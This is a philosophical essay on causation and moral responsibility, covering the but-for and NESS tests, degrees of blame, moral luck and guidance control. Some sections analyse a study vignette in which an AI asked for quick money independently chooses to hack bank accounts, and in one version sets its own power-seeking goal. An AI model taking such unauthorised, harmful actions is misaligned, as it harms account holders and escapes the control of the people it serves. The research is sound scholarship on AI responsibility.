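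Her argument does not refute luck egalitarianism. Rakowski and Arneson could accept it and offer their principles as reactive norms, but they would then have to defend them, perhaps by appeal to fairness between patients. Vincent thinks they have skipped this step. She also makes a bolder claim, that responsibility imposes no practical requirements of its own and only provides a structure within which other considerations determine how to treat people. This is harder to accept. If two people are equally ill and only one can have the bed, many people think it matters at least a little that one of them brought the illness on himself. To defend the bolder claim, Vincent would need to show that this thought always rests on something else, such as deterrence.

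### How strong the links are

No link in the diagram is an entailment as it stands. For example, a driver can cause an injury and have a duty to take care without being outcome-responsible, because he may have taken all the care he should. The thesis's four conditions entail outcome-responsibility, but only because Vincent defines it by them, and they include a breach and a relevance test that the diagram omits. Lagnado and Gerstenberg call the links "justificatory relations", which is about right, because a judgement lower in the diagram needs support from those above it, and usually from a norm as well.

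Virtue gives the weakest support. Vincent says good character can be a reason to forgive someone or reduce their punishment, but never an excuse. If John had been a model son and misbehaved once, his parents might let him off, but he would still be to blame. Lagnado and Gerstenberg illustrate the point with Katie, who missed the vote because she was working extra hours. Had she been with a lover instead, her outcome-responsibility would be the same, but people would blame her more. However, the example mixes character with excuse, because working extra hours speaks well of her and is also a good reason for missing the vote, and a good reason can excuse. A cleaner comparison would be between two people with the same reason but different histories.

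Character also seems to matter more for some burdens than for others. A judge may well be lenient with a careful driver who slips once, but the owner of the car he hit has the same repair bill however careful the driver usually is.

The thesis claims only that liability sometimes depends on outcome-responsibility, so the diagram shouldn't be read as saying that it always does. Vincent's counterexample is a motorist who finds an overturned car on an icy road and has to stop and help, even though she had nothing to do with the crash. One could call that a role-responsibility, since nobody is reacting to anything she did, but other cases are harder to reclassify. In Vincent's 2009 version of Hart's story about the drunken captain, the employer will probably have to pay because the families' claims are far larger than the captain's insurance. And the customer who slips in a shop and breaks a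 vase has breached no duty, so by the four conditions she isn't responsible for the breakage, though many people think she should pay something towards it.

This matters for the control condition because, if every liability rested on outcome-responsibility, it would also rest, through the upper part of the diagram, on the person's capacities. Since some liabilities don't rest on outcome-responsibility, one can consistently require those capacities before ascribing an outcome to someone and still accept strict or vicarious liability. But the fact that a company had to pay doesn't prove that it was outcome-responsible for the harm.

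### The well-behaved child

Vincent's diagram has no link between capacity and virtue, and she defends leaving it out in her paper on the two concepts. She is replying to Garrath Williams, who thinks that a responsible person must be able to judge between the demands that morality and her various roles make on her. In Vincent's example, eight-year-old Jane makes her own lunch, does her homework and looks out for her older brother, John. He is seventeen and skips school, and their parents can't trust him to look after Jane, though they have seen what he can do when he tries. Vincent concludes that Jane is a responsible girl without yet having the capacities of a responsible agent, while John has the capacities and is irresponsible. On her account, the virtue requires only a sincere willingness to act rightly and a history that shows it.

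John's half of the example is convincing. Plenty of capable people are irresponsible, and it would be absurd if their irresponsibility excused them or proved them incapable. Boxer, who thinks a responsible person has perfected her capacities, would have trouble accepting Jane's half.

The case of Jane proves less than Vincent wants. Jane lacks an adult's capacities, but she has many others. She knows that she is supposed to do her homework, and she notices when her brother needs help. Without such capacities she would be like a placid baby or a well-trained dog, which nobody seriously calls responsible. Vincent's own definition requires Jane to be willing to do the right thing, which requires some idea of what the right thing is. So the virtue of responsibility seems to need some capacity, though much less than Williams asks for. Vincent worries that anyone who credits Jane with capacity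 will have to stop excusing her, but that follows only if capacity is all or nothing. If it comes in degrees, her parents can blame her a little for a lie she understood and not at all for a mistake she was too young to avoid.

Vincent's definition has trouble with another of her examples, a person who cannot stop making wounding remarks because of an old head injury. She says that others may call such a person spiteful, as a comment on character, but may not blame them for the remarks. But suppose this person hates what they say and tries every day to hold it back. The definition requires both willingness and a history that shows it. This person is fully willing but has a terrible history, so by that definition they lack the virtue, but "spiteful" still seems the wrong word for them.

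## Causing an outcome

One of Vincent's conditions for answering for an outcome is that the action was necessary for it. English and American lawyers usually start from nearly the same idea, the *but-for test*, and ask whether the victim would have suffered the harm but for what the defendant did. If the driver with the phone had stayed at home, the pedestrian would have crossed the road unhurt, so his driving passes the test. Courts then also require "proximate" cause, which excludes consequences that are too remote or freakish.

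In *Causation in the Law*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal philosopher Michael Moore thinks the but-for test attracts people because they care whether a defendant made a difference. He also says that it counts too many things as causes, as in a car collision, and that it can be impossible to apply with confidence. Suppose someone destroys a tug's life preserver, and a crewman later falls overboard and drowns. Whether the preserver would have saved him depends on whether anyone would have thrown it in time and far enough. A developer who skips a safety test creates the same uncertainty, since nobody can be sure what the safety test would have found or whether the company would have acted on it.

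### Two fires

Ann and Ben, who have never met, each carelessly start a fire near the same house. The fires merge and burn it down, though either alone would have been enough. Without Ann's fire the house would still have burned, so her fire fails the but-for test, and Ben's fails for the same reason. By this test, neither fire caused the house to burn down. Moore reports that when both people were at fault, courts always reject this conclusion and hold each of them liable.

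One way to rescue the test is to describe the harm in more detail. For example, the harm might be that the house burned from both ends at once at ten past three, which required both fires. Moore objects that, with enough detail, everything becomes a cause of everything else. The shop that sold the owner his curtains would have helped to cause the fire, because the house would have burned slightly differently without them.

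The best-known alternative is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Hart and the legal scholar Tony Honoré first described it, and Richard Wright developed it further. Under this test, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without it. The event can be a cause even if there were other sufficient sets.

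Under this test, Ann's fire was a cause. Her fire, the dry timber and the absence of rain were together enough to burn the house without Ben's fire, and the timber and lack of rain would not have been enough without hers. The same reasoning, with Ann's fire left out, makes Ben's a cause too. The but-for test fails because it removes Ann's fire while Ben's is still burning.

If Ann's fire arrives first and Ben's reaches only ashes, most people would say that only Ann's fire burned the house. Defenders of the NESS test agree. They say that Ben's fire was not part of a sufficient set, because there was no house left to burn when his fire arrived.

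Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, argues that this relies on an unexplained idea of what is "sufficient". In his version of Wright's example, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. Wright says that the poisoning and the drinking were not sufficient for her death, because she also had to be alive when the poison took effect. Halpern replies that they were sufficient without that condition, because either she was alive and the poison killed her, or she was already dead. To explain why the poison didn't cause her death, one has to say how it would have killed her, which requires already knowing what causes what. Halpern prefers to write out a causal model, with a variable for each relevant event and an equation for how each depends on the others. He accepts that people may disagree about the model.

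Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (2005), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Moore's later replaced, records a different objection to the NESS test. People need reliable generalisations to know that some conditions were enough for an outcome, and critics say that these exist mainly for inorganic processes such as fire, while human decisions follow no settled pattern. Many AI systems present the same difficulty because they can respond to the same request with different actions on different occasions, so it may be impossible to list conditions that were enough to make a system act as it did. The but-for test is often easier to use with such systems, since the system would not have done the harm if nobody had given it the task.

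### Free acts that break the chain

Both tests still leave many causes. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), Hart and Honoré argued that lawyers narrow these down by the same common-sense principles that people use outside the law. Their main principle is that the consequences of an act usually stop at a later voluntary act or a coincidence.

Hart and Honoré illustrate this with a forest fire, an example also used in Pomona College's class notes *Responsibility and causation*. A man throws a lighted cigarette into the brush, and a breeze fans the flames as they are dying out. The man has still burned the forest, because a breeze is too ordinary to count as an intervention. The lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare classify it, in Hart and Honoré's terms, as a "mere circumstance". If there is no wind, but a stranger pours petrol on the dying flames because he wants the forest to burn, the fire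 is the stranger's doing, even though it would not have happened without the cigarette.

Honoré gives two reasons for treating deliberate acts this way. First, the most persuasive explanation of an event usually points to something abnormal or to someone who meant it to happen. For example, "a stranger poured petrol on it" explains a forest fire better than "someone dropped a cigarette". Second, he thinks the principle gives people a sense of who they are. Without it, a student's success in an exam would belong equally to the parents, teachers and doctors who made it possible.

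Critics find the principle too vague for hard cases. If a careless motorist injures a pedestrian and the hospital then gives her the wrong treatment, critics would rather ask who should bear the risk of bad treatment than whether the mistake was abnormal enough to break the causal chain. The principle also has clear exceptions, such as a night guard who forgets to check the lock at a bank. If a burglar gets in, the guard is still to blame, even though the burglar acted freely and deliberately, because keeping burglars out was the guard's job. A developer whose job includes preventing a certain kind of misuse is in much the same position.

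### Whether an AI's choice breaks the chain

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) includes a story that makes a good test case. Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", without mentioning any crime. The system considers various options, decides to hack into bank accounts, and causes millions of dollars in losses.

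Moore lists seven conditions that a later person's act must meet under English and American law to relieve the earlier person of responsibility. The table applies them to the AI's decision to hack the bank.

| Condition | The AI's decision |
|---|---|
| It came after the defendant's act | Yes |
| It contributed significantly to the harm | Yes |
| The defendant did not supply the motive | Doubtful, because Brown supplied the goal and the AI chose the means |
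| The actor was highly culpable, usually by intending the harm | No, if an AI cannot be culpable |
| The actor's movements were not reflexes or done while asleep | Probably, though people dispute whether an AI has a will |
| No threat, necessity or legal duty compelled the actor | Yes, unless its training left it no real choice |
| The actor was a responsible agent, and not very young, insane or very drunk | No, on the usual view |

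On the usual view of AI, the hacking does not clear Brown, because the AI is neither culpable nor a responsible agent, and its act is more like that of a small child. If an adult sends a four-year-old to fetch "something nice" from a shop and the child comes back with a toy that wasn't paid for, the adult can't reply that the child chose it freely. Whether the adult is to blame depends on what he expected. Anyone who thinks an AI could be a responsible agent should give a different answer about Brown, and would also have to decide whether his request supplied the motive.

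Some of Hart and Honoré's reasoning still applies to the AI. The AI chose hacking from several ways to reach a goal, so its decision explains the loss much better than Brown's wish for money does. The argument about identity fits less well, because an AI that takes no pride in its achievements has no need to keep them separate from Brown's. But Brown does have a sense of identity, and he could fairly object to being counted as a bank robber because of three words he typed.

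In law, a coincidence or an extraordinary storm can break the causal chain without anyone being at fault. The AI's decision might do the same, even if the AI is not an agent. Brown could argue that his request led to something just as abnormal. But Honoré distinguishes later events from conditions that already existed. A victim's unusually thin skull never breaks the chain, however rare such skulls are, because the victim had it before the blow. If the AI was already disposed to rob banks whenever someone asked it for quick money, Brown's request triggered an existing condition, and his case is closer to the thin skull than to the storm. If the AI could easily have done something harmless instead, it is more plausible to compare its decision to a later event.

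Courts may not need to settle this. California, for example, has barred defendants from pleading that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Legal liability also does not always require having caused the harm. An employer, for instance, may have to pay for an employee's wrong.

### Degrees of causal responsibility

The account so far treats causation as all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* gives a formula for how much an act mattered to an outcome. Lagnado and Gerstenberg applied this formula to Katie's missed vote. A cause scores 1/(k + 1), where k (N in Katie's case) is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the act decisive. An act that was not a cause scores 0.

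Suppose Mr B beats Mr G by 6 votes to 5. If any one of Mr B's six voters had switched, Mr G would have won, so each of their votes was decisive. For each of them, k is 0 and the score is 1. Now suppose Mr B wins 11–0. A voter's vote becomes decisive only after five others switch, making the count 6–5. So k is 5, and each of the eleven voters scores 1/6.

The scores do not have to add up to one, because they are not shares of a total. They add up to 6 in the close election and 11/6 in the landslide. In the close election, each of the six voters can truthfully say that Mr B would have lost without her, even though the other five can say the same. The law often takes a similar view. Moore notes that when people together cause a loss, each of them is commonly liable for all of it.

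The measure also gives reasonable scores in Halpern's forest fire example, in which lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. If either would have been enough to start the fire, each scores 1/2. If the wood was so wet that it took both, each scores 1. The lightning scores the same as the arsonist because the measure covers only causal responsibility.

Halpern calls this "admittedly a naive definition", partly because it counts changes without considering their size. Suppose one voter controls 1,000 votes, which she may split between candidates, and another controls a single vote. Both support Mr B. The second voter scores 1/2, because splitting the 1,000 votes differently would make the single vote decisive, and the new split counts as only one change.

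*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) criticises the measure because it considers only the smallest group that could have made the difference. Suppose a manager could have stopped a payment together with either of two clerks, but nobody could have stopped it alone. Each of the three scores 1/2, although the manager belongs to both of the pairs that could have stopped the payment and each clerk to only one. The paper proposes using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among players. For every order in which the three could join a group, the rule credits the person whose arrival gives the group the power to stop the payment. That is the manager in four of the six orders and each clerk in one, so the manager gets 2/3 and the clerks 1/6 each. Unlike Chockler and Halpern's scores, these shares add up to one. They suit comparisons between people,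 while Chockler and Halpern's score is better for measuring how close a particular person came to being decisive.

Chockler and Halpern keep foresight separate by defining a *degree of blame*, the score a person should have expected before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets scores 1 and the others score 0. If each thought his own rifle as likely as any other to be the live one, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. The calculation can use what someone believed or what he should have believed. Suppose a doctor has no idea that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and it kills a patient who has the condition. His degree of blame is 0 based on what he believed, but high based on what he should have believed if he should have read about the danger and checked.

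Even the degree of blame differs from blame in the ordinary sense, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out a person's intentions and alternatives, which they think are needed for moral judgement. Their example is President Truman, who was certainly a cause of the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but deciding whether he acted wrongly also requires asking what else he could have done.

### How people judge members of a team

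Lagnado and Gerstenberg describe experiments that tested whether people use anything like this measure. In one, contestants in an imaginary game show each had to click on a moving dot enough times before time ran out. Some teams won only if every member succeeded, some needed just one success, and others had mixed rules. After seeing who had succeeded, participants rated how responsible one player, A, was for the team's result. Each participant made 36 ratings.

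Player A's rating rose with A's score on Chockler and Halpern's measure. It also rose with A's *criticality*, which is how much people had expected A to matter, as with Katie's vote. Criticality is the drop in the team's chance of winning if A fails instead of succeeding, divided by its chance if A succeeds. If A and B must both succeed, the team cannot win when A fails, so A's criticality is 1. If one success is enough and B has an even chance of succeeding, the team's chance falls from 1 to 1/2 when A fails, so A's criticality is 1/2. A weighted average of the two factors accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

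One comparison shows that people were not applying the but-for test alone. Suppose both players on a team fail. If one success would have been enough to win, A could have changed the result by succeeding. If both players had to succeed, the team would have lost even if A had succeeded. Participants nevertheless held A more responsible in the second game, where the team had needed A's success from the start.

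The researchers also asked a different group to judge how far the parts of a machine had caused it to pass or fail a test. These ratings closely matched the earlier ones, with a correlation of 0.95. People don't blame machine parts, so when they rate an AI as a major cause of an outcome, they may be treating it much as they would a faulty component.

Some participants used only criticality, and others used only how close A came to being decisive. Lagnado and Gerstenberg suggest that the first group may want to ignore what A couldn't control, such as how the teammates did. Whether people should judge A this way is part of the dispute over whether outcomes should affect blame at all.

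### A user, an AI and a developer

Carro and Lagnado used Henry Brown's story to study how people judge a chain that includes an AI. They recruited about 690 people in Britain and the United States for five online studies. Each participant read one version of the story and rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it had caused the losses, how far it could have foreseen them and how much it was to blame. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each party.

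The first study, with 50 people, used the version in which Brown asks only for money. On average, participants rated the AI 80 for causing the losses and Brown 42. The second study, with about 160 people, compared three levels of AI agency. At the low level, Brown told the AI to hack the bank. At the moderate level, he set the goal and the AI chose the means. At the high level, he only told the AI about his political ambitions and his hope of raising money, and it decided to seek power and then to hack the bank. The third study, with 160 new participants, reversed the roles in the low and moderate versions, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking.

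| Version | Brown: cause, blame | AI: cause, blame |
|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the AI to hack the bank | 82, 87 | 62, 47 |
| Brown asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 51, 50 | 80, 74 |
| The AI sets its own goal and hacks the bank | 48, 49 | 78, 73 |
| The AI orders Brown to hack the bank | 84, 87 | 56, 57 |
| The AI asks for money and Brown chooses hacking | 93, 94 | 27, 26 |

Much of this fits Hart and Honoré's account. When one party asked only for money and the other chose to rob a bank, participants gave most of the causal responsibility to the party that chose. When the instruction was to hack the bank, they held the human, Brown, more causally responsible than the AI, whether he gave the order or carried it out. Carro and Lagnado think this is because participants saw an obedient AI as having little autonomy, while a human who receives such an order can refuse. Participants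 therefore treated Brown's obedience as largely breaking the causal chain back to the AI, but did not treat the AI's obedience as breaking the chain back to Brown.

The high-agency version fits Hart and Honoré's principle less well. Brown only talked about his plans in that version, so by their principle he should have had almost no responsibility for the robbery. His ratings still averaged 48 for causing it and 49 for blame, about the same as when he had asked the AI for money, though it is hard to say what he did wrong. Perhaps some participants thought that anyone who sets off a disaster must share responsibility for it, or chose a number near the middle because they were unsure.

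The causal ratings also did not simply follow the but-for test. When Brown ordered the hacking, participants thought the losses would have been about equally unlikely without him or without the AI, but they rated him as much more of a cause than the AI.

The fourth study, with another 160 people, added the company that developed the AI. In the low-agency version, the developer had found in testing that the system could plan attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants rated the developer about as causal as Brown, though they blamed Brown more. In the moderate-agency version, the developer had not tested the system properly, and participants rated the developer about as causal as the AI that did the hacking.

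Adding the developer lowered Brown's ratings compared with the second study, especially when he had asked only for money, but left the AI's largely unchanged. Brown's ratings fell even though the new moderate-agency story made him look worse by adding that he had left the AI unsupervised while he went shopping. His causal contribution had not shrunk, since on Chockler and Halpern's measure someone whose act was decisive scores 1 however many other acts were also decisive. Participants seem to have treated responsibility partly as something to be divided, although nobody had told them to make the ratings add up to a fixed total.

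The fifth study makes that look more likely. It described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When Brown asked only for money, his average causal rating was 25, compared with 51 when a different group read about a single system. He typed the same request in both stories. The harm a person caused can't depend on whether someone describes a machine as one thing or two, so at least some of this difference probably comes from the description.

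### What lay judgements can show

Hart and Honoré thought that legal causation should follow common sense. Lagnado and Gerstenberg argue in *Causation in legal and moral reasoning* (2017) that legal concepts of causation are closely related to everyday causal reasoning. If they are right, experiments like these can help predict how jurors will react to an accident involving an AI. The experiments can also test claims about ordinary usage. The role reversal, for example, is evidence against the claim that people treat an AI's choice just like a human's.

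The evidence is limited even for this purpose, because all five studies used variations on one bank robbery. Readers of the moderate-agency story were also told that the AI "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously", whereas jurors would have to work out how autonomous the system was, probably while experts disagreed.

Moore doubts that lay judgements can settle who is responsible, because he finds it implausible that someone's responsibility should depend on what most people think about the nature of causation. He is surely right about Ann's fire, which helped to burn down the house whatever anyone thinks. His point is weaker when everyone agrees on the causes and the question is which of them to hold against whom, because people's shared practices more plausibly matter there. But those practices can be unfair, as they may be when people blame Brown for talking about his political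 ambitions.

Carro and Lagnado say that their results count against the idea of a responsibility gap, because participants still held humans causally responsible even when the AI had the leading role. This doesn't follow, because the gap is supposed to arise when nobody did anything blameworthy, and in the fourth study the developer had either ignored a warning or failed to test properly. No participant read about a developer who had tested the system thoroughly and a user who had supervised it carefully. The version in which Brown innocently asks for money and no developer is mentioned is closer to such a case, and there participants put most of the blame on the AI. If an AI cannot be blameworthy, that result roughly fits the description of a responsibility gap.

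## Control as more than causing

Ann's fire was a cause of the house burning down, but she may not have controlled what happened to the house. Having "control over an outcome" can mean at least three things: that someone caused it, could have prevented it, or guided it in response to reasons. Usually all three are true. When a sober driver turns right, she causes the turn, could have gone left, and steers by what she sees and where she wants to go.

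A driving lesson can separate causing an outcome, guiding it and being able to prevent it. A pupil decides to turn right and does so. His instructor also wants to go right, and she would have used the car's dual controls to turn right herself if he had shown any sign of doing something else. The pupil caused the turn and guided it, but he could not have prevented it. The instructor could have prevented it by braking, but she neither steered the car nor did anything to make it turn. (Philosophers disagree about whether letting something happen can count as causing it.) The driver who had her first seizure caused her collision but could neither prevent nor guide it.

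An agent who performed the action or caused the outcome has *causal control*, although some writers use that term for whatever control an agent actually has. *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (Fischer, 1997) uses the usual names for the other two kinds, calling the pupil's control *guidance control* and the instructor's power to make things go differently *regulative control*. The seizure case shows that causal control is not enough for blame, but it does not show which of the other two kinds blame requires.

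### The two assassins

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) gives a strict version of the control condition, the *control principle*: we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control. So we should not judge two people differently if they differ only in things beyond their control. This seems right for two careful drivers, one of whom kills a dog that runs into the road. That driver may feel worse, but he is no more to blame than the other.

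Suppose two assassins fire at their victims with the same intention and skill. One kills his victim, but the other's bullet hits a passing bird. Neither could control whether a bird got in the way, so by the control principle they are equally to blame. But most people blame the killer more, and the law usually punishes murder more heavily than attempted murder. In *Moral Luck*, Nagel (1979) uses the title phrase for cases like this, where people still judge someone for an aspect of what he did that depended on factors beyond his control.

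Negligence raises the same puzzle. If a truck driver fails to have his brakes checked and nothing happens, he will blame himself slightly, if at all. If instead a child runs into the road and he cannot stop in time, he will blame himself for the death. Nagel suggests that in such cases overall blame behaves like the product of the person's fault and the seriousness of the harm. This fits the case of the driver with the seizure, who was not at fault, so the product is zero however bad the injury.

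Kant and Adam Smith thought that people should judge only the will or the intention, not its results. Nagel replies that luck affects intentions too. He borrows Joel Feinberg's example of a coughing fit, which can interrupt a decision just as a bird can interrupt a bullet. Luck also affects the situations people face. A man who became an officer in a concentration camp might have led a quiet life if he had moved to Argentina in 1930. Temperament and the earlier events that lead a person to choose as he does also depend on luck. If people ignored everything that depends on luck, they would have nothing left to judge.

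Nagel resists the conclusion that the control principle is too strict, because he thinks that when people notice a new way in which someone lacked control, they feel that it matters. This is true of the bird but less true of temperament, since many people who learn that a cruel man was born with a cruel streak go on blaming him for what he does with it. Nagel himself says that the ordinary judgements come back as soon as the argument is over. This gives some reason to look for a kind of control that people can have despite luck in their background.

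### Frankfurt's example

Regulative control is the obvious candidate because "I had no choice" is a familiar excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) traces such excuses to the principle in its title, that a person is responsible for what she has done only if she could have done otherwise.

In *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argued that this principle is false. *Frankfurt-Style Cases and the Significance of the First Impression* recounts his example, in which Black wants Jones to shoot a rival but would rather not reveal this. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones is going to decide against it, Black will step in and make sure Jones shoots anyway. Jones decides to shoot for his own reasons, and Black does nothing.

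Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black. Frankfurt argues that circumstances can make an act unavoidable without helping to bring it about. Black's readiness to interfere had no influence on Jones, so Jones can't use it as an excuse.

*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes a common reply, the "flicker of freedom". Black needs some sign that Jones is about to decide against shooting, perhaps a moment of hesitation. Jones could have given that sign, so he had an alternative, though only a small one.

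Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, answers with a thought experiment. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that someone has no alternatives and is therefore not responsible, then adds one alternative, that the person might have blushed involuntarily. It is hard to believe that this could make him responsible. Fischer admits that the argument isn't decisive. It also works better for a blush than for some other signs. If the sign is that Jones starts thinking seriously about sparing his rival, the alternative is something he could do on purpose, and it has some moral importance. Still, people blame Jones because he decided to shoot a man, and they would hardly stop if they learned that Black was watching for a blush.

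### Guidance control

If Jones is responsible without regulative control, he must have had some other kind of control. Fischer and Mark Ravizza say it was guidance control, which a person has over an action when it comes from his own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. By "mechanism" they mean the kind of process that led to the action, such as ordinary deliberation, hypnosis or an irresistible urge. To test whether a process responds to reasons, they hold it fixed and ask what the agent would have done given different reasons. Jones shot after ordinary deliberation, and Black's interference would have been a different process, so they leave it out of the test.

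A mechanism becomes the agent's own when he takes responsibility for it, which people normally do while growing up. To do this, he has to see that his choices affect the world, accept that other people may fairly resent or thank him for them, and base this view of himself on evidence. Alfred Mele objected that a philosopher who became convinced that nobody is ever responsible would stop accepting other people's resentment as fair, and so, on this account, would escape responsibility for everything he did afterwards. In reply, Fischer was willing to drop the second requirement and keep the other two.

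Responsiveness to reasons has two parts, which Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out as follows.

- The mechanism must be *regularly receptive*. There must be a range of possible situations in which the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise and recognises it. Some of these reasons must be moral ones, and the pattern of what he recognises has to make sense.
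- The mechanism must be at least *weakly reactive*. There must be at least one possible situation in which the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason.

Suppose you buy a concert ticket for $50. You would have recognized that $5 million was too much to pay, so you are receptive to at least one reason not to buy it. But if you would not have recognized that $6 million was also too much, and nothing explains the difference, the pattern of reasons you recognize makes no sense and you are not responsible for buying the ticket.

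The requirement for reactivity is much weaker because people can be responsible even when weak-willed. The driver who was reading messages on his phone probably knew it was dangerous and did it anyway. He would have put the phone down if he had seen a police car, which is enough to make him weakly reactive. Fischer and Ravizza defend this low standard by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any.

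### From actions to consequences

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska. Fischer and Ravizza (1998) observe in *Responsibility for Consequences* that people are less interested in how the captain steered than in the huge oil slick that followed. An account of control therefore has to cover both what people do with their bodies and what happens as a result.

Fischer and Ravizza extend guidance control by adding a second stage. The mechanism behind the bodily movement must respond to reasons, as before, and the outcome must also depend on the movement. Fischer's simplified version has two conditions:

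1. In some possible situation, the same kind of mechanism operates, the agent has a reason to move differently, and he does so.
2. If he had moved in that different way, and the same kind of process had led from his movement to the outside world, the outcome would not have happened.

When they apply the second condition, they ignore any *triggering event* that did not occur. A triggering event is one that would have started a new chain of causes leading to the same outcome. Suppose a second gunman was waiting to shoot the victim if the first assassin lost his nerve. The victim would then have died anyway, but the second gunman's shot would have been a triggering event, so they ignore it. Without that shot, the victim would have lived if the first assassin had not fired, so the first assassin had guidance control of the death.

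That assassin still needed luck, because he had no control over whether a bird would get in the way. Guidance control of an outcome therefore requires less control than the control principle does. It explains how the successful assassin can be responsible for a death, but it doesn't remove the luck that separates him from the assassin who hit a bird.

### The child and the sharks

The hardest cases for this account concern failures to act. In one example, John is walking by the sea and notices a child in trouble some way from the shore. He thinks a rescue would be easy, but he can't be bothered and walks on. The child drowns. Unknown to John, sharks in the water would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer thinks John is responsible for not trying to save the child but not for failing to save the child.

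John's inability to save the child does not seem enough to explain why he isn't responsible in the shark case. Frankfurt proposed a version without sharks, in which John never considers a rescue, but would have been overcome by an irresistible desire to do something else if he had even started to. He couldn't have saved the child in this version either, yet he does seem responsible for failing to.

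Guidance control explains why the two versions differ. In the shark version, the second condition fails because the child would have drowned even if John had swum out. In Frankfurt's version, both conditions hold, because John's decision came from ordinary thinking, not from the irresistible desire, and the child would have lived if he had swum out.

Clarke (2011), in *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*, shows that this solution depends too much on what counts as a triggering event. Suppose the sharks are in a pen, and a man on the shore would have opened the gate if John had tried to reach the child. Fischer and Ravizza count the opening of the gate as a triggering event, so they ignore it and conclude that John is responsible for not saving the child. Clarke asks what they would say if nobody was guarding the gate, but a shark, excited by John's splashing, would have broken it open.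 He thinks it makes no difference whether a man or a shark opens the gate, and that John isn't responsible in either case, because the sharks would have reached him.

Clarke suggests a simpler requirement for omissions, that a person is responsible for not doing something only if he would have been able to do it had he intended to. John fails this test whenever the sharks can get to him, whether or not they start out in a pen. He passes it in a version where someone monitors his thoughts and would have kept him from intending to help, because nothing would have stopped him once he had the intention. Clarke's test is easier to apply, and it keeps what was right in Frankfurt's example. But it is only a necessary condition, so it could replace the second stage of Fischer and Ravizza's account but not the first.

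### Fred and Tony

The first stage has its own problem, because it tests what a mechanism can do in general, while blame concerns the reasons a person had at the time. Mele gives the example of Fred, whose agoraphobia is so severe that he has not left his house in ten years. Fred would go outside if the house were on fire, so he is weakly reactive. If a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any, he could also have reacted to an invitation to a wedding next door, and he is responsible for missing it. But most people would say he couldn't help missing the wedding.

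Fischer agrees that this is a hard case, and suggests strengthening the account with "spheres of responsiveness". Someone who reacts only to extreme reasons, such as a fire, might then not be responsive enough. Fischer concedes that the border may be hard to draw. He develops a second defence in Fischer (2006), *A Reply to Pereboom, Zimmerman and Smith*. There he treats responsibility as only a "gateway" to blame. Whether a responsible person deserves blame also depends on how hard it was to resist the urge and on how they acquired their values. On this view, Fred could be responsible for staying at home without being to blame for it.

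Todd and Tognazzini make a similar objection about receptivity. Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can see that anyone else's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he cannot see this about yours. If the pattern of reasons he recognizes makes sense overall, he has guidance control and is responsible for slapping you, although he could not see why he shouldn't. If the pattern does not make sense, he isn't responsible even when he slaps someone else, such as Jessica, knowing he shouldn't.

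To fix this, Todd and Tognazzini require that the agent could also have recognised the reason actually present. Fischer had moved in this direction two years earlier, when he told Derk Pereboom that the mechanism must have the power to respond to the actual incentive. These changes make the theory less exact but closer to what people ordinarily ask, which is whether this person could see why not to do this and how hard it would have been to stop.

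### Whether outcomes change blame

Even if the successful assassin had guidance control of his victim's death, the death may not make him more blameworthy than the assassin who hit the bird. *Blameworthiness and Causal Outcomes* (Talbert 2024) examines Carolina Sartorio's principle that if a person is responsible for one thing, and that thing causes another, she is also responsible for the second, provided she meets the epistemic condition. By this principle, the killer is responsible for the death because he is responsible for firing, his shot caused the death, and he knew that it would. The other assassin is responsible only for firing and trying to kill. Sartorio holds a similar principle for blame. She also reasons that, if luck in results matters at all, the sharks make John less blameworthy, because his decision did no harm.

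Talbert thinks the sharks make no difference to how blameworthy John is. To be blameworthy is to be a fitting target of resentment, and he thinks resentment is fitting only when someone has shown too little regard for others. Neither a death nor the fact that someone caused it is itself a lack of regard. John cared just as little about the child whether or not there were sharks in the water.

Talbert can accept that the killer is responsible for the death. He suggests that responsibility is a kind of control that people can have over outcomes as well as actions, but that having this control over an outcome does not make a person more blameworthy. He also accepts the phrase "to blame for the death" if it means only that the death resulted from motives the killer is already to blame for. Andrew Khoury goes further, holding that people are responsible only for their "willings", never for what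 follows from them.

Demirtas (2023), in *Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI*, reaches much the same conclusion as Khoury by comparing three people who each decide to injure someone with a rock. Suzy throws hers and hits Sally. Billy throws his, but the wind blows it off course. Timmy starts to throw, but the wind pushes his arm back. Timmy has caused nothing outside his own mind and body, but he is clearly to blame. His decision, awareness and intention must be enough to explain this, and Suzy and Billy had these too. Demirtas concludes that causing an injury is not needed to explain why anyone is to blame. He infers that no one is to blame for what an AI system does, since that is at most a consequence of what people do.

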